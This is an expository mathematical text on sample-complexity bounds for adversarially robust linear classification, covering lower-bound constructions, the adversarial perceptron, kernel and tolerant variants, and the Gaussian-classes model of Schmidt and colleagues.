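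For the Euclidean norm, the three deviations from the mean sum to zero and have a fixed sum of squares, so they lie on a circle in three-dimensional space. Varying t_i moves them along a short arc of this circle. In units of 2Δ/3, they start at (0, 1, −1) and end at about (0.5, 0.65, −1.15). For other norms with finite p, the appendix uses the convexity of (1/√d − x)^q to show that suitable g₁ and g₂ exist and that neither changes faster than t.

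For an ℓ_∞ adversary, the ties are unnecessary. The dual norm is then ℓ₁, and as long as all the c_i are positive, ‖c‖₁ is their sum, which is √d wherever the gaps are. The appendix still uses the triples, with g₁(t) = g₂(t) = t/2.

With the ties in place, λ_a has the same value Λ for every distribution in the family. Under a given choice of t₁, …, t_{d/3}, a sample has likelihood (1/(d(1 − 2Λ)R))ⁿ if no example lies inside a gap, and zero otherwise. For each triple, the sample therefore restricts t_i to an interval I_i that depends only on the examples nearest to the three gaps. The posterior is uniform on the box I₁ × … × I_{d/3}, so the t_i remain independent given the sample.

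### The aspect ratio

The two data points furthest apart are the start of one segment and the end of another, at distance R√3. The margin, which is the Euclidean distance from the data to the hyperplane, is RΛ/‖c‖₂. Since Λ is at least 1/9 and ‖c‖₂ is at most 2 (see the appendix), the margin is at least R/18 and the aspect ratio is at most 18√3, or about 31, in every dimension.

This figure does not quite fit the theorem, which is stated for every family of distributions with aspect ratio at most ρ, with ρ > 20. The last lines of the proof require only ρ > 10. The mismatch is harmless because the estimates are loose. For small Δ, Λ is very close to 2/9 and ‖c‖₂ is very close to 1, so the aspect ratio is about 4.5√3, or 7.8, in every norm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention that a tighter analysis would give a smaller number.

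### The robust loss of a misplaced hyperplane

Suppose the learner returns a hyperplane that crosses segment i at v_i + b_i u, while the true gap center is at v_i + a_i u. Let λ_b be the value of λ that belongs to b. The learner's classifier fails to be robust at every point of the segment within λ_b of b_i. If b_i is larger than a_i, this affects the positive data from a_i + λ_a up to b_i + λ_b, and if it is smaller, the same length of negative data fails on the other side. Adding up the d segments and dividing by the total length gives

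L_r ≥ [ Σ|a_i − b_i| + d(λ_b − λ_a) ] / (d(1 − 2Λ)).

The term d(λ_b − λ_a) can be negative. A hyperplane that is less tilted than the true one has a narrower unsafe zone on all d segments at once, which could make up for some of the misplacement. The appendix proves that this saving is never more than half of Σ|a_i − b_i|, which leaves

L_r ≥ (1/(2d)) Σ|a_i − b_i|.

If a linear classifier's decision boundary does not cross a segment, the classifier gives the whole segment one label. It therefore mislabels one of the two classes there, which adds about 1/(2d) to its standard loss.

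### The width of the posterior

The interval I_i can be short only if the sample contains an example close to one of the three gaps. If we lower t_i from its true value, the first gap moves into the negative data on its segment, and the other two move into the positive data on theirs. The value stays possible until one of the gaps reaches an example. Because g₁ and g₂ change no faster than t, t_i must move by at least the smallest of the distances from the three edges to their nearest examples before this happens.

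Each segment receives about n/d examples, so all three distances, including the smallest, are of order d/n as a fraction of the segment. The expected length of I_i is therefore at least of order d/n. The appendix states this bound for sufficiently large n.

If t_i is uniform on an interval of length ℓ, its expected distance from any fixed number is at least ℓ/4. For a fixed sample, the learner's b is fixed, so we can average the bound on the robust loss over the posterior. Keeping only the first segment of each triple, we get an expected robust loss of at least

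(1/(2d)) × (d/3) × (1/4) × E[ℓ] = E[ℓ]/24,

which is of order d/n. As this holds on average over the family, some distribution in the family gives the learner a loss of at least this size.

The smallest of the three distances averages about d/(5.4n), so the proof yields only roughly d/(130n), compared with the heuristic d/(2n). The gap is partly due to the ties, which leave d/3 unknown quantities instead of d.

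### A hundred dimensions and a million examples

With d = 100, n = 1,000,000 and a Euclidean adversary with r = 1, each segment has about 2.5 units of data and receives about 10,000 examples. The example nearest to each edge of a gap is on average 0.00025 away, so the window of possible gap centers, ignoring the ties, is about 0.0005 wide. The midpoint of the window is on average 0.000125 from the true center. Dividing that distance by 2.5 gives an expected robust loss of 0.00005, which is d/(2n).

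Only the nearest example on either side of each gap affects this estimate, so at most 200 of the million examples matter. Discarding the rest would not change the posterior. A learner that received one example from the very edge of each gap would know every center, because it knows the width of the gaps.

We can bound the standard loss of the maximum-margin classifier using Monfrini and Guermeur's bound on the number of leave-one-out mistakes. The smallest sphere around all the segments has a diameter of at most R√5 and the margin is at least R/4.5, so there are at most about 101 such mistakes. The expected standard loss is therefore at most about 101/n, whatever the dimension.

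For d = 100, this guarantee is 0.0001, twice the heuristic robust loss, so comparing the two rates shows no advantage for standard learning. An advantage appears in higher dimensions. For example, with d = 10,000 and a billion examples, the robust loss is about 0.000005 and the standard loss is at most about 0.0000001.

The standard loss on these distributions is far below the guarantee, even for d = 100. The true hyperplane separates the sample with margin 1, so the maximum-margin classifier has a margin of at least 1 on the sample. It can therefore mislabel negative data on a segment only if no example falls in the last unit of length before the gap, and positive data only if none falls in the first unit after it. Each of these stretches has probability 0.4/d, so all n examples miss a given one with probability about e^(−0.4n/d). For d = 100 and n = 1,000,000, this is e^(−4000). A sample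 of this size determines every label but still leaves a small, measurable error in the position of every gap.

### How large the sample has to be

According to the theorem, the robust loss is at least cd/n for every n > 0, where c is a constant. This cannot hold for n < cd, because cd/n then exceeds 1. The proof requires n to be considerably larger than cd, since the gap positions vary only within a small range. If examples on a segment are typically farther apart than the width of this range, the learner gets almost no information about the t_i from the sample but still loses little, since any guess within the range is nearly right.

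The size of the range depends on Lemma 28 of the appendix. It chooses Δ small enough that the gradients of ‖c‖_q and ‖c‖₂, as functions of a, have a Euclidean length of at most d^(−5/2) throughout the cube where every a_i is within Δ of ½. In the Euclidean case the two functions are the same and equal √(1 + V), and the gradient has the length

√V / √(1 + V).

In the cube, V can be as large as dΔ², when half of the a_i are at one end of the range and half at the other. The lemma therefore requires √d Δ to be at most about d^(−5/2), so Δ must be at most about d^(−3). The posterior intervals have length of order d/n, so they fit into a range of this size only if n is at least of order d⁴.

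For d = 100, the smallest suitable n is above 100 million. With a million examples, the range of t_i is about 0.0000003, but a learner could locate t_i from the sample only to within about 0.00006. The argument in the appendix then guarantees a robust loss of only about 0.00000001, several thousand times less than the heuristic value.

A looser lemma is enough. The proof uses Lemma 28 mainly to limit the saving from a less tilted hyperplane, and for this we can use the fact that ‖c‖_q is a convex function of a, since it is a norm of a vector whose entries are linear in a plus a constant. A convex function lies above its tangent planes, and in the Euclidean case the partial derivatives at a are (a_i − ā)/√(1 + V), none of which is larger than Δ in absolute value. It follows that for every b, inside the cube or not,

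d(λ_a − λ_b) ≤ (2/9) d Δ Σ|a_i − b_i|.

This is at most half of Σ|a_i − b_i| if Δ ≤ 9/(4d). The inequality also removes the need for the second half of the appendix's argument, which moves b into the cube through five successive adjustments. With Δ = 9/(4d), the sum of squares V is only 1.5/d, so the gaps stay close to 2r and the aspect ratio is still at most 7.8. The posterior intervals now fit into the range once n is of order d², or about 10,000 for d = 100, so a million examples are enough. The same condition on n ensures that the loss of a hyperplane that misses a whole segment, 1/(2d), is greater than d/(2n).

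A linear learner then needs on the order of d/ε examples to reach an expected robust loss of ε, if ε is below about 1/d. With the value of Δ from Lemma 28, the proof would establish this only for ε below about 1/d³.

For an ℓ_∞ adversary, Lemma 28 is just as restrictive, because it also limits the gradient of ‖c‖₂. But the proof needs that limit only to keep the aspect ratio bounded, and Δ of order 1/√d is small enough for this. The entries of c always add up to √d, so ‖c‖₁ is never below √d, its value at the true positions. Misplacing a hyperplane therefore never narrows its unsafe zone, and n only has to be of order d^(3/2). The theorem does not cover p = 1, where q is infinite and ‖c‖_q is the largest entry of c. The largest entry has a kink where all the a_i are equal, so even a small unevenness in the positions widens every gap in direct proportion.

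### Learners that return other classifiers

Bhattacharjee and colleagues state the theorem for any algorithm, but their bound on the robust loss compares the true hyperplane with another hyperplane, so it covers only linear classifiers. Whether the theorem holds for any algorithm depends on the norm and the choice of Δ.

Against an ℓ_∞ adversary, the argument for improper learners on a single segment does apply to each segment here, because every gap is exactly 2r long in the ℓ_∞ norm. A classifier of any shape therefore has at least as many expected failures on a segment as the threshold at the midpoint of the window.

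The ℓ_∞ case needs no triples either. If we draw the a_i independently from an interval of width 1/√d around ½, every learner has expected robust loss at least about d/(2n) when n is well above d^(3/2). This proves the heuristic value as a lower bound for this norm, up to a correction that vanishes as n grows.

Nonlinear classifiers have a little room to be robust against a Euclidean adversary, because the gaps are 2r√(1 + V) long, slightly more than 2r. A learner could cut each segment separately, with a small piece of a plane perpendicular to it. The segments are R√2, or about 6.4r, apart, so the cuts do not interfere. Each cut is robust if it lies within about rV/2 of the center of its gap, and a learner eventually achieves this on all the segments. From then on its robust loss falls exponentially in n/d, as it did on a single segment with a gap wider than 2r.

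In the published construction Δ does not depend on n, so the nonlinear learner eventually does better than d/n. With Δ of order d^(−3), the tolerance is of order d^(−5) times the segment's length, and this happens once n is far above d⁶. With the larger value Δ = 9/(4d), n only has to be a few times d². So for a fixed family of this kind and a Euclidean adversary, the restriction to linear classifiers is necessary for the d/n bound.

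However, the theorem requires only some hard distribution for each n, so we can choose Δ based on n. As Δ shrinks, the tolerance shrinks in proportion to Δ², but the range of positions shrinks only in proportion to Δ. If Δ = 1/√n, the tolerance is about 0.03d/n as a fraction of the segment, and the posterior intervals average about 0.5d/n. The argument with two examples that the adversary can move to the same point then still works for most points of an interval. If we count only the first segment in each triple, every learner has an expected robust loss of at least about d/(20n) when d = 100 and n = 1,000,000. In general, n must be well above d² for the intervals to fit into the range.

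With this fix, the claim holds for every learner in the Euclidean case if n is large enough. When n is between d and d², the same construction gives a bound of order 1/d, which is weaker than d/n.

### Why the ordinary lower bound is not enough

A bound of order d/n is much older than robust learning. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* recounts that Blumer et al. and Ehrenfeucht et al. proved in the late 1980s that any learner for a class of VC dimension d needs at least on the order of d/ε examples. The robust loss is never smaller than the standard loss, so robust learning needs at least as many. Bhattacharjee et al. note that Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal used an argument of this type in 2018 to obtain a lower bound of order d/n for robust linear classifiers.

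The difference comes from the distributions. The classical hard distributions, such as the one in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016), give unpredictable labels to d rare points. Some labelings of these points rule out a large margin, because the squared aspect ratio is then at least of order d.

The basis vectors e₁, …, e_d show how this happens. Linear classifiers can label them in every possible way. If half of them are positive and half are negative, the averages of the two halves are 2/√d apart, so the margin is 1/√d. The vectors are √2 apart, so the aspect ratio is √(2d). For d = 10,000 this is about 141, while the parallel segments keep an aspect ratio of 7.8. On the segments, a learner knows almost every label after a moderate number of examples and is uncertain only about the positions of the edges.

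When d is at most 200, the aspect ratio √(2d) is at most 20, so the basis vectors, scaled up to make the margin at least r, belong to the family in the theorem, at least for a Euclidean adversary. The ordinary bound then already gives a robust loss of order d/n, but the standard loss on these vectors is just as large. The parallel segments are needed to make the robust loss large while keeping the standard loss small, and the general guarantees establish this only when d is much larger than ρ².

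Larsen and Schalburg's proof for large-margin classifiers shows where the margin stops helping. They build on a method of Grønlund and colleagues, who project the data and the classifier to k random directions and round the classifier to a grid. This leaves only about e^(ck) classifiers, for some constant c, so a bound that covers all of them doesn't depend on d. For data in the unit ball and k of order ln(γ²n)/γ², the projection and rounding change a typical point's distance from the hyperplane by up to γ/2. This is acceptable for standard loss, because a point that was at distance γ on the correct side stays on that side.

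With a Euclidean adversary, the robust loss also counts examples within distance r of the hyperplane as errors. On the parallel segments, the closest data lie exactly at that distance, so even a slight change can turn a safe example into an error. The required number of directions, k, grows as the inverse square of the tolerance, so when the tolerance is small enough, k exceeds d and the projection no longer reduces the dimension.

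No construction with linear classifiers can raise the bound much above d/n. According to *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020), the robust loss of these classifiers has a VC dimension of at most d + 1, so robust empirical risk minimization on linearly r-separable data achieves a loss of order d/n up to a logarithmic factor. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) reports that robust and standard learning need essentially the same number of examples in their respective worst cases, even when no linear classifier fits the data.

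## Extra margin: when the dimension drops out

In the parallel-segments construction, the closest data points are exactly distance r from the only robust hyperplane. When the classes are further apart, the sample bound can depend on the extra distance instead of the dimension, and a simple algorithm reaches a robust loss of order 1/n in any number of dimensions.

### Robust margin and robust aspect ratio

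Expanding every data point into its ball of radius r, in the adversary's norm, turns the positive data into a larger set S_r⁺ and the negative data into a larger set S_r⁻. The robust margin γ_r is the largest Euclidean distance that a separating hyperplane can keep from both sets, and the robust aspect ratio is

ρ_r = (Euclidean diameter of S_r⁺ and S_r⁻ together) / γ_r.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues introduced both quantities. After the expansion, robust learning means separating two larger sets in the ordinary way, so both quantities use Euclidean lengths, as the ordinary margin and aspect ratio do.

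For a Euclidean adversary, the expansion shortens the margin by r and lengthens the diameter by 2r. In the example with two squares, the margin is 1 and the diameter is about 10.8. At r = 0.5, the robust margin is 0.5 and the diameter is about 11.8, so their ratio ρ_r is about 23.5. The square of this ratio, which determines the sample size, is about 116 at r = 0, 554 at r = 0.5 and 15,800 at r = 0.9. It grows without bound as r approaches 1.

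For an ℓ_∞ adversary, the balls are cubes with a Euclidean diameter of 2r√d. They reduce the data's distance to a hyperplane with weight vector w by r‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which lies between r and r√d. A bound in terms of ρ_r does not contain d explicitly, but the robust margin and the diameter can still depend on it.

In their introduction, Bhattacharjee and colleagues state the result for data linearly separable at radius r + s, using s in place of the robust margin. This is correct for p ≥ 2, because the Euclidean distance to a hyperplane is then at least the ℓ_p distance. For p < 2, the Euclidean distance can be smaller by a factor of up to d^(1/p − 1/2), so the Euclidean definition of the margin is safer.

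On the parallel segments, the expanded data touch the hyperplane, so the robust margin is zero and ρ_r is infinite. An upper bound in terms of ρ_r is therefore compatible with the lower bound of order d/n.

### The adversarial perceptron

The perceptron is one of the oldest algorithms for linear classifiers. It goes through the examples one at a time and corrects its weight vector whenever it mislabels one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add an attack before each check. If a hyperplane through the origin separates the expanded data, their algorithm runs as follows:

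1. Start with w = 0.
2. Take the next example (x, y) and find the point z within distance r of x that makes y⟨w, z⟩ as small as possible.
3. If y⟨w, z⟩ ≤ 0, replace w by w + yz. Otherwise keep w.
4. After the last example, return the linear classifier with weight vector w and threshold 0.

The attack in step 2 can be computed without a search. By the dual-norm formula, the smallest value of y⟨w, z⟩ is y⟨w, x⟩ − r‖w‖_q, which a Euclidean adversary reaches at z = x − yrw/‖w‖₂.

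For the same two squares, with r = 0.5 and a Euclidean adversary, suppose the first example is (2, 2) with label +1. While w is zero, every z gives the same value, so the algorithm may use x itself, and w becomes (2, 2). The second example is (−1.5, 1) with label −1. Its inner product with w is −1, so the current classifier labels it correctly and an ordinary perceptron would not update w. But the point is only 0.35 from the decision boundary, and the attack moves it to about (−1.15, 1.35), where the inner product is +0.41. The algorithm therefore subtracts this attacked point and obtains w ≈ (3.15, 0.65). The new boundary is much closer to vertical and is about 1.27 from the second example.

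### Why the number of updates is limited

Let R be the largest Euclidean length of any point in the expanded sets. Let u be the unit normal vector of a hyperplane through the origin that keeps distance γ_r from both sets. Then y⟨u, z⟩ ≥ γ_r for every point z that the attack can produce. If w_t is the weight vector after t updates, two inequalities hold:

- Every update raises ⟨u, w⟩ by y⟨u, z⟩, which is at least γ_r. Hence ⟨u, w_t⟩ ≥ tγ_r.
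- Every update changes the squared length from ‖w‖² to ‖w‖² + 2y⟨w, z⟩ + ‖z‖². The middle term is at most zero, because the algorithm updates only when y⟨w, z⟩ ≤ 0, and the last term is at most R². Hence ‖w_t‖ ≤ R√t.

Since u has length 1, ⟨u, w_t⟩ cannot exceed ‖w_t‖. So tγ_r ≤ R√t, which gives

t ≤ R²/γ_r².

This is the classical perceptron proof with attacked points in place of examples. The attack may move the same example to a different place each time, but the new point always lies in the expanded sets, which is enough for the proof. For the two squares with r = 0.5, R is about 5.9, so the algorithm makes at most 138 updates, no matter how many examples it receives or how often it goes through them.

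### From updates to robust loss

Now run the algorithm on n + 1 independent examples. Ties aside, example t triggers an update exactly when the classifier trained on the first t − 1 examples is not robust there. The probability of an update at step t is therefore the expected robust loss after t − 1 training examples. These probabilities add up to at most R²/γ_r², so the expected robust loss, averaged over training on 0, 1, …, n examples, is at most

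R²/(γ_r²(n + 1)).

Bhattacharjee and colleagues state their theorem for the algorithm that uses all n examples, but the proof in their appendix covers a variant that stops after a randomly chosen number of them. The proof therefore bounds the average loss over stopping times, and the loss after the last example could be higher than that average.

A learner can avoid the random stop by cycling through the sample until a full pass produces no update. The leave-one-out argument then applies. Leaving out an example that never triggered an update does not change the run, and the final classifier is robust at that example. At most R²/γ_r² of the n + 1 examples ever trigger an update, so the expected robust loss has the same bound as before.

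If the separating hyperplane does not pass through the origin, the appendix shifts the data so that one example lies at the origin and appends an extra coordinate equal to the diameter of the sample. The attack leaves this coordinate alone. The change lengthens the data by a factor of at most √2 and shortens the margin by a factor of at most √2, so the bound becomes about 4ρ_r²/n. (The shift and the extra coordinate both come from the sample. To keep the examples independent, as the averaging argument requires, one would fix both in advance from a known bound on the data.)

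Against a Euclidean adversary, the maximum-margin classifier benefits from extra margin too. By the leave-one-out proof, a failure of robustness on a left-out example requires a weight of at least (1 − r/γ)/R², where R is now the largest length of an unexpanded data point. This is positive as soon as γ exceeds r, and the total weight is at most 1/γ², so at most

R²/(γ(γ − r))

left-out examples fail. The difference γ − r appears here only to the first power. With R = 10, γ = 1 and r = 0.9, this gives at most 1,000 failures, compared with about 12,000 for the perceptron. The argument does not carry over to an ℓ_∞ adversary, who can lower the inner product by r‖w‖₁, which may be √d times as much. The perceptron bound holds for every norm.

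### How much margin it takes to beat d/n

Robust empirical risk minimization reaches a robust loss of order d/n, up to a logarithm, with or without extra margin. The perceptron bound is smaller when ρ_r² is below d, which means that the robust margin must exceed the diameter of the expanded data divided by √d. With a diameter of 10 and d = 10,000, this threshold is 0.1. The two bounds compare as follows, constants and logarithms aside:

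| Robust margin | Dimension-free bound | Bound from the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40,000/n | 10,000/n |
| 0.1 | 10,000/n | 10,000/n |
| 0.5 | 400/n | 10,000/n |
| 1 | 100/n | 10,000/n |

With a robust margin of 0.5, a learner needs about 40,000 examples for a robust loss of 0.01, while the dimension-based bound gives a million. Including the factor of 4 for a free threshold would raise the margin at which the two counts are equal from 0.1 to 0.2.

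In lower dimensions, the data need more margin before the dimension-free bound becomes useful. Suppose we widen the gaps on 100 parallel segments with r = 1, so that the data keep a distance of 1.001 from the hyperplane. The expanded data have a diameter of about 9.8 and a robust margin of 0.001, so ρ_r² is about 96 million. With a million examples, the dimension-free bound is far above 1 and therefore useless, while d/n is 0.0001. The robust margin would have to be about as large as r before ρ_r² fell below the dimension, 100.

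Bhattacharjee and colleagues contrast their perceptron result with a 2019 bound by Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels. In that bound, requiring robustness can introduce an extra factor of d^(1/q), where d is the dimension. The perceptron result has no separate dependence on d when the data has enough extra margin.

### Kernel classifiers

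A kernel classifier uses a function K(x, x′), the kernel, which gives the inner product ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ of two inputs after a nonlinear map φ, whose target space may have infinitely many dimensions. The kernel version of the adversarial perceptron keeps a list of attacked points z_j with their labels y_j and scores an input x by summing y_jK(z_j, x) over the list. For each new example (x, y), it looks for the point z within distance r of x that minimizes y times the score. If the resulting value is zero or negative, it adds (z, y) to the list.

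The two inequalities use only inner products, so they hold after the map as well. Let R be the largest length of an image φ(z) of any point in the expanded sets, and let γ_r^K be the distance that a hyperplane through the origin can keep from all these images. The expected robust loss is then at most of order R²/((γ_r^K)²n). (The appendix prints this fraction upside down in its final theorem, but the proof gives it this way round.)

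The attack is harder to compute than in the linear case because the score is generally not linear in z, so its minimum has no closed form. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest standard optimization methods or, for simple kernels, gradient descent. Their bound assumes that the search finds the true minimum. If the search sometimes misses a successful attack, the algorithm skips an update it should have made. The limit on the number of updates still holds, but it then bounds only the probability that this particular search finds a successful attack, and the true robust loss can be larger.

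Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not prove a matching lower bound for kernels. In the linear construction, every data point has a ball of the same shape and size, so the construction can place all the data exactly r from one hyperplane and give every gap the same width. After a kernel map, the shape and size of the ball's image depend on where the point is. For example, the kernel K(x, x′) = x²x′² on the real line corresponds to φ(x) = x². With r = 0.1, the ball around x = 1 maps to the interval from 0.81 to 1.21, while the ball around x = 10 maps to the interval from 98.01 to 102.01, which is ten times as long. A construction would have to control these distortions at every gap, and moving a gap would change them again. The upper bound tends to infinity as γ_r^K tends to zero, as in the linear case. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take this as a sign that kernels behave similarly, but a growing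 upper bound is not evidence that learning is hard.

### Counting iterations instead of examples

Adversarial training updates a classifier on attacked examples. On separable data, researchers first studied how much computation it requires. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) fixes a training set with Euclidean margin γ and an attack radius r < γ, then counts the iterations until the decision boundary is at least a given distance from every training point.

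Their negative result concerns a learner that, in each round, may choose any hyperplane that separates the training data and all earlier attacked points. Two training points are enough to make this slow: γv with label +1 and −γv with label −1, for some unit vector v. The learner can return hyperplanes with margin at most ε for about

½ exp(c(d − 1)ε²/(γ + ε)²)

rounds, where c is a constant and ε ≤ r. Suppose the learner has used a unit normal vector w that passes the first point at distance ε. The attack adds the point γv − rw. Another unit normal vector w′ with the same small margin also labels this new point correctly, as long as ⟨w, w′⟩ is below ε/r. In high dimension, exponentially many unit vectors are close enough to perpendicular to satisfy this for every pair, and the learner can go through them one by one.

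Gradient descent on the attacked examples avoids the problem. For logistic regression, Charles and colleagues proved that it reaches margin r after a number of iterations polynomial in 1/(γ − r), where γ − r is the Euclidean robust margin. Gradient descent on the original examples may need a number exponential in 1/(γ − r), with an exponent of order 100 when γ − r = 0.01.

The adversarial perceptron also needs only polynomially many updates. It makes at most R²/γ_r² updates before it completes a pass without one, at which point every training point is more than r from the hyperplane. However, these iteration counts don't measure how many samples are needed. In the two-point example, the learner has all the data from the start and can still take exponentially many iterations to find a robust classifier.

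### Learning with tolerance

The robust margin puts the slack into the data. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, put it into the learner's goal instead. They compare the learner's robust loss at radius r with the best robust loss in the class at a slightly larger radius (1 + τ)r, where τ > 0 is the tolerance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's classifier A_S must satisfy

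L_r(A_S, D) ≤ inf over h in H of L_{(1+τ)r}(h, D) + ε.

One argument for extra margin is that nobody knows exactly how far an adversary can move an input, so it makes little sense to insist on the best classifier for one exact radius.

If some linear classifier has zero robust loss at the larger radius and the adversary is Euclidean, the data have a robust margin of at least τr. But the definition of tolerant learning also covers data without such a margin, and tolerance can make the task much easier on those data. For the single segment with L = 4.5, r = 1 and a gap exactly 2 wide, if τ = 0.1, the threshold at the center of the gap fails at radius 1.1 on all data within 0.1 of the gap, which is 0.2/2.5, or 8 percent, of the data. No threshold does better, so a tolerant learner is allowed a robust loss of up to 8 percent plus ε. The lower bounds of order 1/n and d/n describe much smaller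 losses, so they do not apply to tolerant learning.

Ashtiani and colleagues gave two algorithms for general hypothesis classes. Their bounds use the VC dimension v and the doubling dimension of the space, which measures how many balls of half the radius are needed to cover a ball. In d-dimensional Euclidean space, the doubling dimension is of order d.

The first algorithm is a version of a method already common in practice. It moves each training point at random, trains an ordinary learner on the moved points, and then labels every input by a majority vote over nearby points. If some hypothesis has zero robust loss at the larger radius, this takes on the order of

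v(1 + 1/τ)^(O(d))/ε

examples. With τ = 0.1 the base is 11, and even an exponent of only d = 10 gives a factor of 26 billion. Without tolerance, Ashtiani and colleagues show, the method can fail altogether.

The second algorithm represents its classifier by a small subset of the training examples. It needs about dv ln(1 + 1/τ)/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, and works even if no hypothesis in the class is robust. For τ = 0.1 and d = 10, the factor d ln(1 + 1/τ) is now about 24. Without tolerance, the best known bound for general classes can be exponential in v.

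*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* reached a similar bound with a simpler procedure:

1. Use robust empirical risk minimization at radius (1 + τ)r to choose a hypothesis h.
2. Label every point z by the majority label that h gives to the ball of radius τr around z.

Suppose the smoothed classifier is wrong at some point z within distance r of an example x. Then h is wrong on at least half of the ball of radius τr around z. This ball lies inside the ball of radius (1 + τ)r around x and takes up a fraction (τ/(1 + τ))^d of its volume, so h is wrong on at least half that fraction of the larger ball. A set of k test points in the larger ball is therefore enough to detect the error, with k of order v divided by the fraction of the ball where h is wrong.

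An adversary with only k possible moves raises the VC dimension of the robust loss to at most v log k. The tiny volume fraction therefore enters the bound only through its logarithm, which is of order d ln(1 + 1/τ). If some hypothesis has zero robust loss at the larger radius, the sample size is, up to logarithmic factors,

(v(ln v + d ln(1 + 1/τ)) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The test points appear only in the proof, so the algorithm doesn't need to find them. A second version labels each input like its nearest point on a fixed grid. It doesn't require a perfectly robust hypothesis, but its sample bound scales with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The only condition either version places on the class is finite VC dimension.

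The smoothed classifier usually lies outside the class. Leaving the class is unavoidable in general, because in every dimension there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, even with tolerance. In *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) avoided this obstacle by considering only regular classes. A class is regular if, roughly, every point lies in some ball to which the classifier gives a single label, which excludes isolated points and thin spikes. A proper learner that uses a version of robust empirical risk minimization is enough for these classes.

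Their adversary may have a region of any shape around each point, and the tolerance is a distance s added to all the regions. If D is the largest diameter of a region, the learner needs on the order of

vd ln(dD/(εsδ))/ε²

examples. It also needs good access to the regions. If it can only draw random points from them, it may need on the order of (D/s)^d draws.

Without tolerance, proper learning can fail even for linear classifiers when regions can have any shape. Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues proved this for hyperplanes within distance W of the origin. They divide a sphere of radius slightly larger than W into patches and place 3m negative examples, each with a highly artificial region made of patches. Every allowed hyperplane cuts the sphere, so its classifier labels part of some patch +1. Each patch belongs to the regions of m examples, so every classifier fails on at least m of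 them. The data come from 2m of the 3m examples, and the best classifier fails only on the other m. After m draws, the learner cannot tell which m examples were left out. With probability at least 1/7, its robust loss exceeds 1/8, although some allowed classifier has zero robust loss.

For linear classifiers and balls of a fixed radius, the tolerant bounds do not improve on robust empirical risk minimization. Since v is d + 1 in this case, a bound of order vd grows as d², while robust empirical risk minimization needs a sample proportional to d and the perceptron may need even less. The tolerant bounds are useful for other classes. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) extends the bounds to metric spaces without a finite doubling dimension, using the logarithm of the number of small balls needed to cover the space. A 2026 result on bagging removes the tolerance terms.

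### Polyhedra with a margin

A margin also helps with learning polyhedra, which are intersections of several halfspaces. Patel and Vempala (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin*, gave an algorithm for k halfspaces in d dimensions whose running time is

2^(O(√(d log(1/μ) log k)))

times a polynomial factor, where μ is the margin divided by the largest length of a data point. Earlier algorithms took time exponential in k or in 1/μ.

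The result bounds running time and standard loss, but not robust loss. The margin assumption applies to the data and the true polyhedron. The algorithm combines halfspaces chosen at random from those that fit a sample, and the proof does not show that their boundaries stay away from the rest of the data.

Patel and Vempala use the term "robust distribution" for data that lie at least a fixed distance from every point with a different label. This is the counterpart of linear r-separability because the true polyhedron has zero robust loss at any smaller radius. They prove that a relative distance of μ in this sense guarantees a margin of at least μ²/2 if the data include a positive example. The margin can be much smaller than the distance because a point beyond the tip of a sharp corner can be far from the polyhedron and still violate each halfspace by very little. An adversary has to cover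 the distance to the polyhedron, so for curved or many-sided boundaries the margin to a hyperplane no longer measures how robust a classifier is.

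## Two Gaussian classes: the earlier lower bound and its limits

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gave the first proof that robustness takes more examples than accuracy. It studied two Gaussian classes, which are not separated because their tails always overlap, so no classifier has zero loss. In this model, a single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that is robust in the ℓ_∞ norm takes about √d examples, up to a logarithm, where d is the dimension. A small sample leaves the direction from one class center to the other uncertain, and examples near the boundary carry no more information about that direction than the rest.

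### One example is enough for accuracy

Let θ be a vector of Euclidean length √d, for instance one whose entries are all +1 or −1. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + σg,

where the d entries of g are independent standard normal variables. The class centers θ and −θ are 2√d apart, and σ sets the spread of each class around its center. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow with the dimension, up to a constant times d^(1/4).

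Write Φ̄(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. A linear classifier with weight vector w and threshold 0 has standard loss

Φ̄( ⟨w, θ⟩ / (σ‖w‖₂) ).

The best weight vector is θ, with a loss of Φ̄(√d/σ). A learner with one example (x, y) can use w = yx, which is θ plus noise. For large σ, the noise is much longer than θ but nearly perpendicular to it. The inner product ⟨w, θ⟩ therefore stays close to d, while the length of w is about σ√d, compared with √d for θ. The standard loss of w is about Φ̄(√d/σ²), which is below 1 percent if σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4).

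### Robustness needs about √d examples

An ℓ_∞ adversary with radius r can lower the score y⟨w, x⟩ by r‖w‖₁, so the robust loss is

Φ̄( (⟨w, θ⟩ − r‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) ).

The errors in the d entries of w mostly cancel in the inner product with θ. In ‖w‖₁ they add up, because every entry counts with its absolute value. Suppose the learner averages yᵢxᵢ over n examples. Each entry of w then has noise of standard deviation σ/√n, and as long as the noise dominates, ‖w‖₁ is about dσ√(2/(πn)). The robust loss falls below one half only when r‖w‖₁ is smaller than ⟨w, θ⟩, which is about d. This requires roughly

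n > (2/π) r²σ²,

or order r²√d examples when σ is of order d^(1/4). Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many are enough for a robust loss of 1 percent at any radius up to 1/4. At radii below d^(−1/4)/4, one example is enough.

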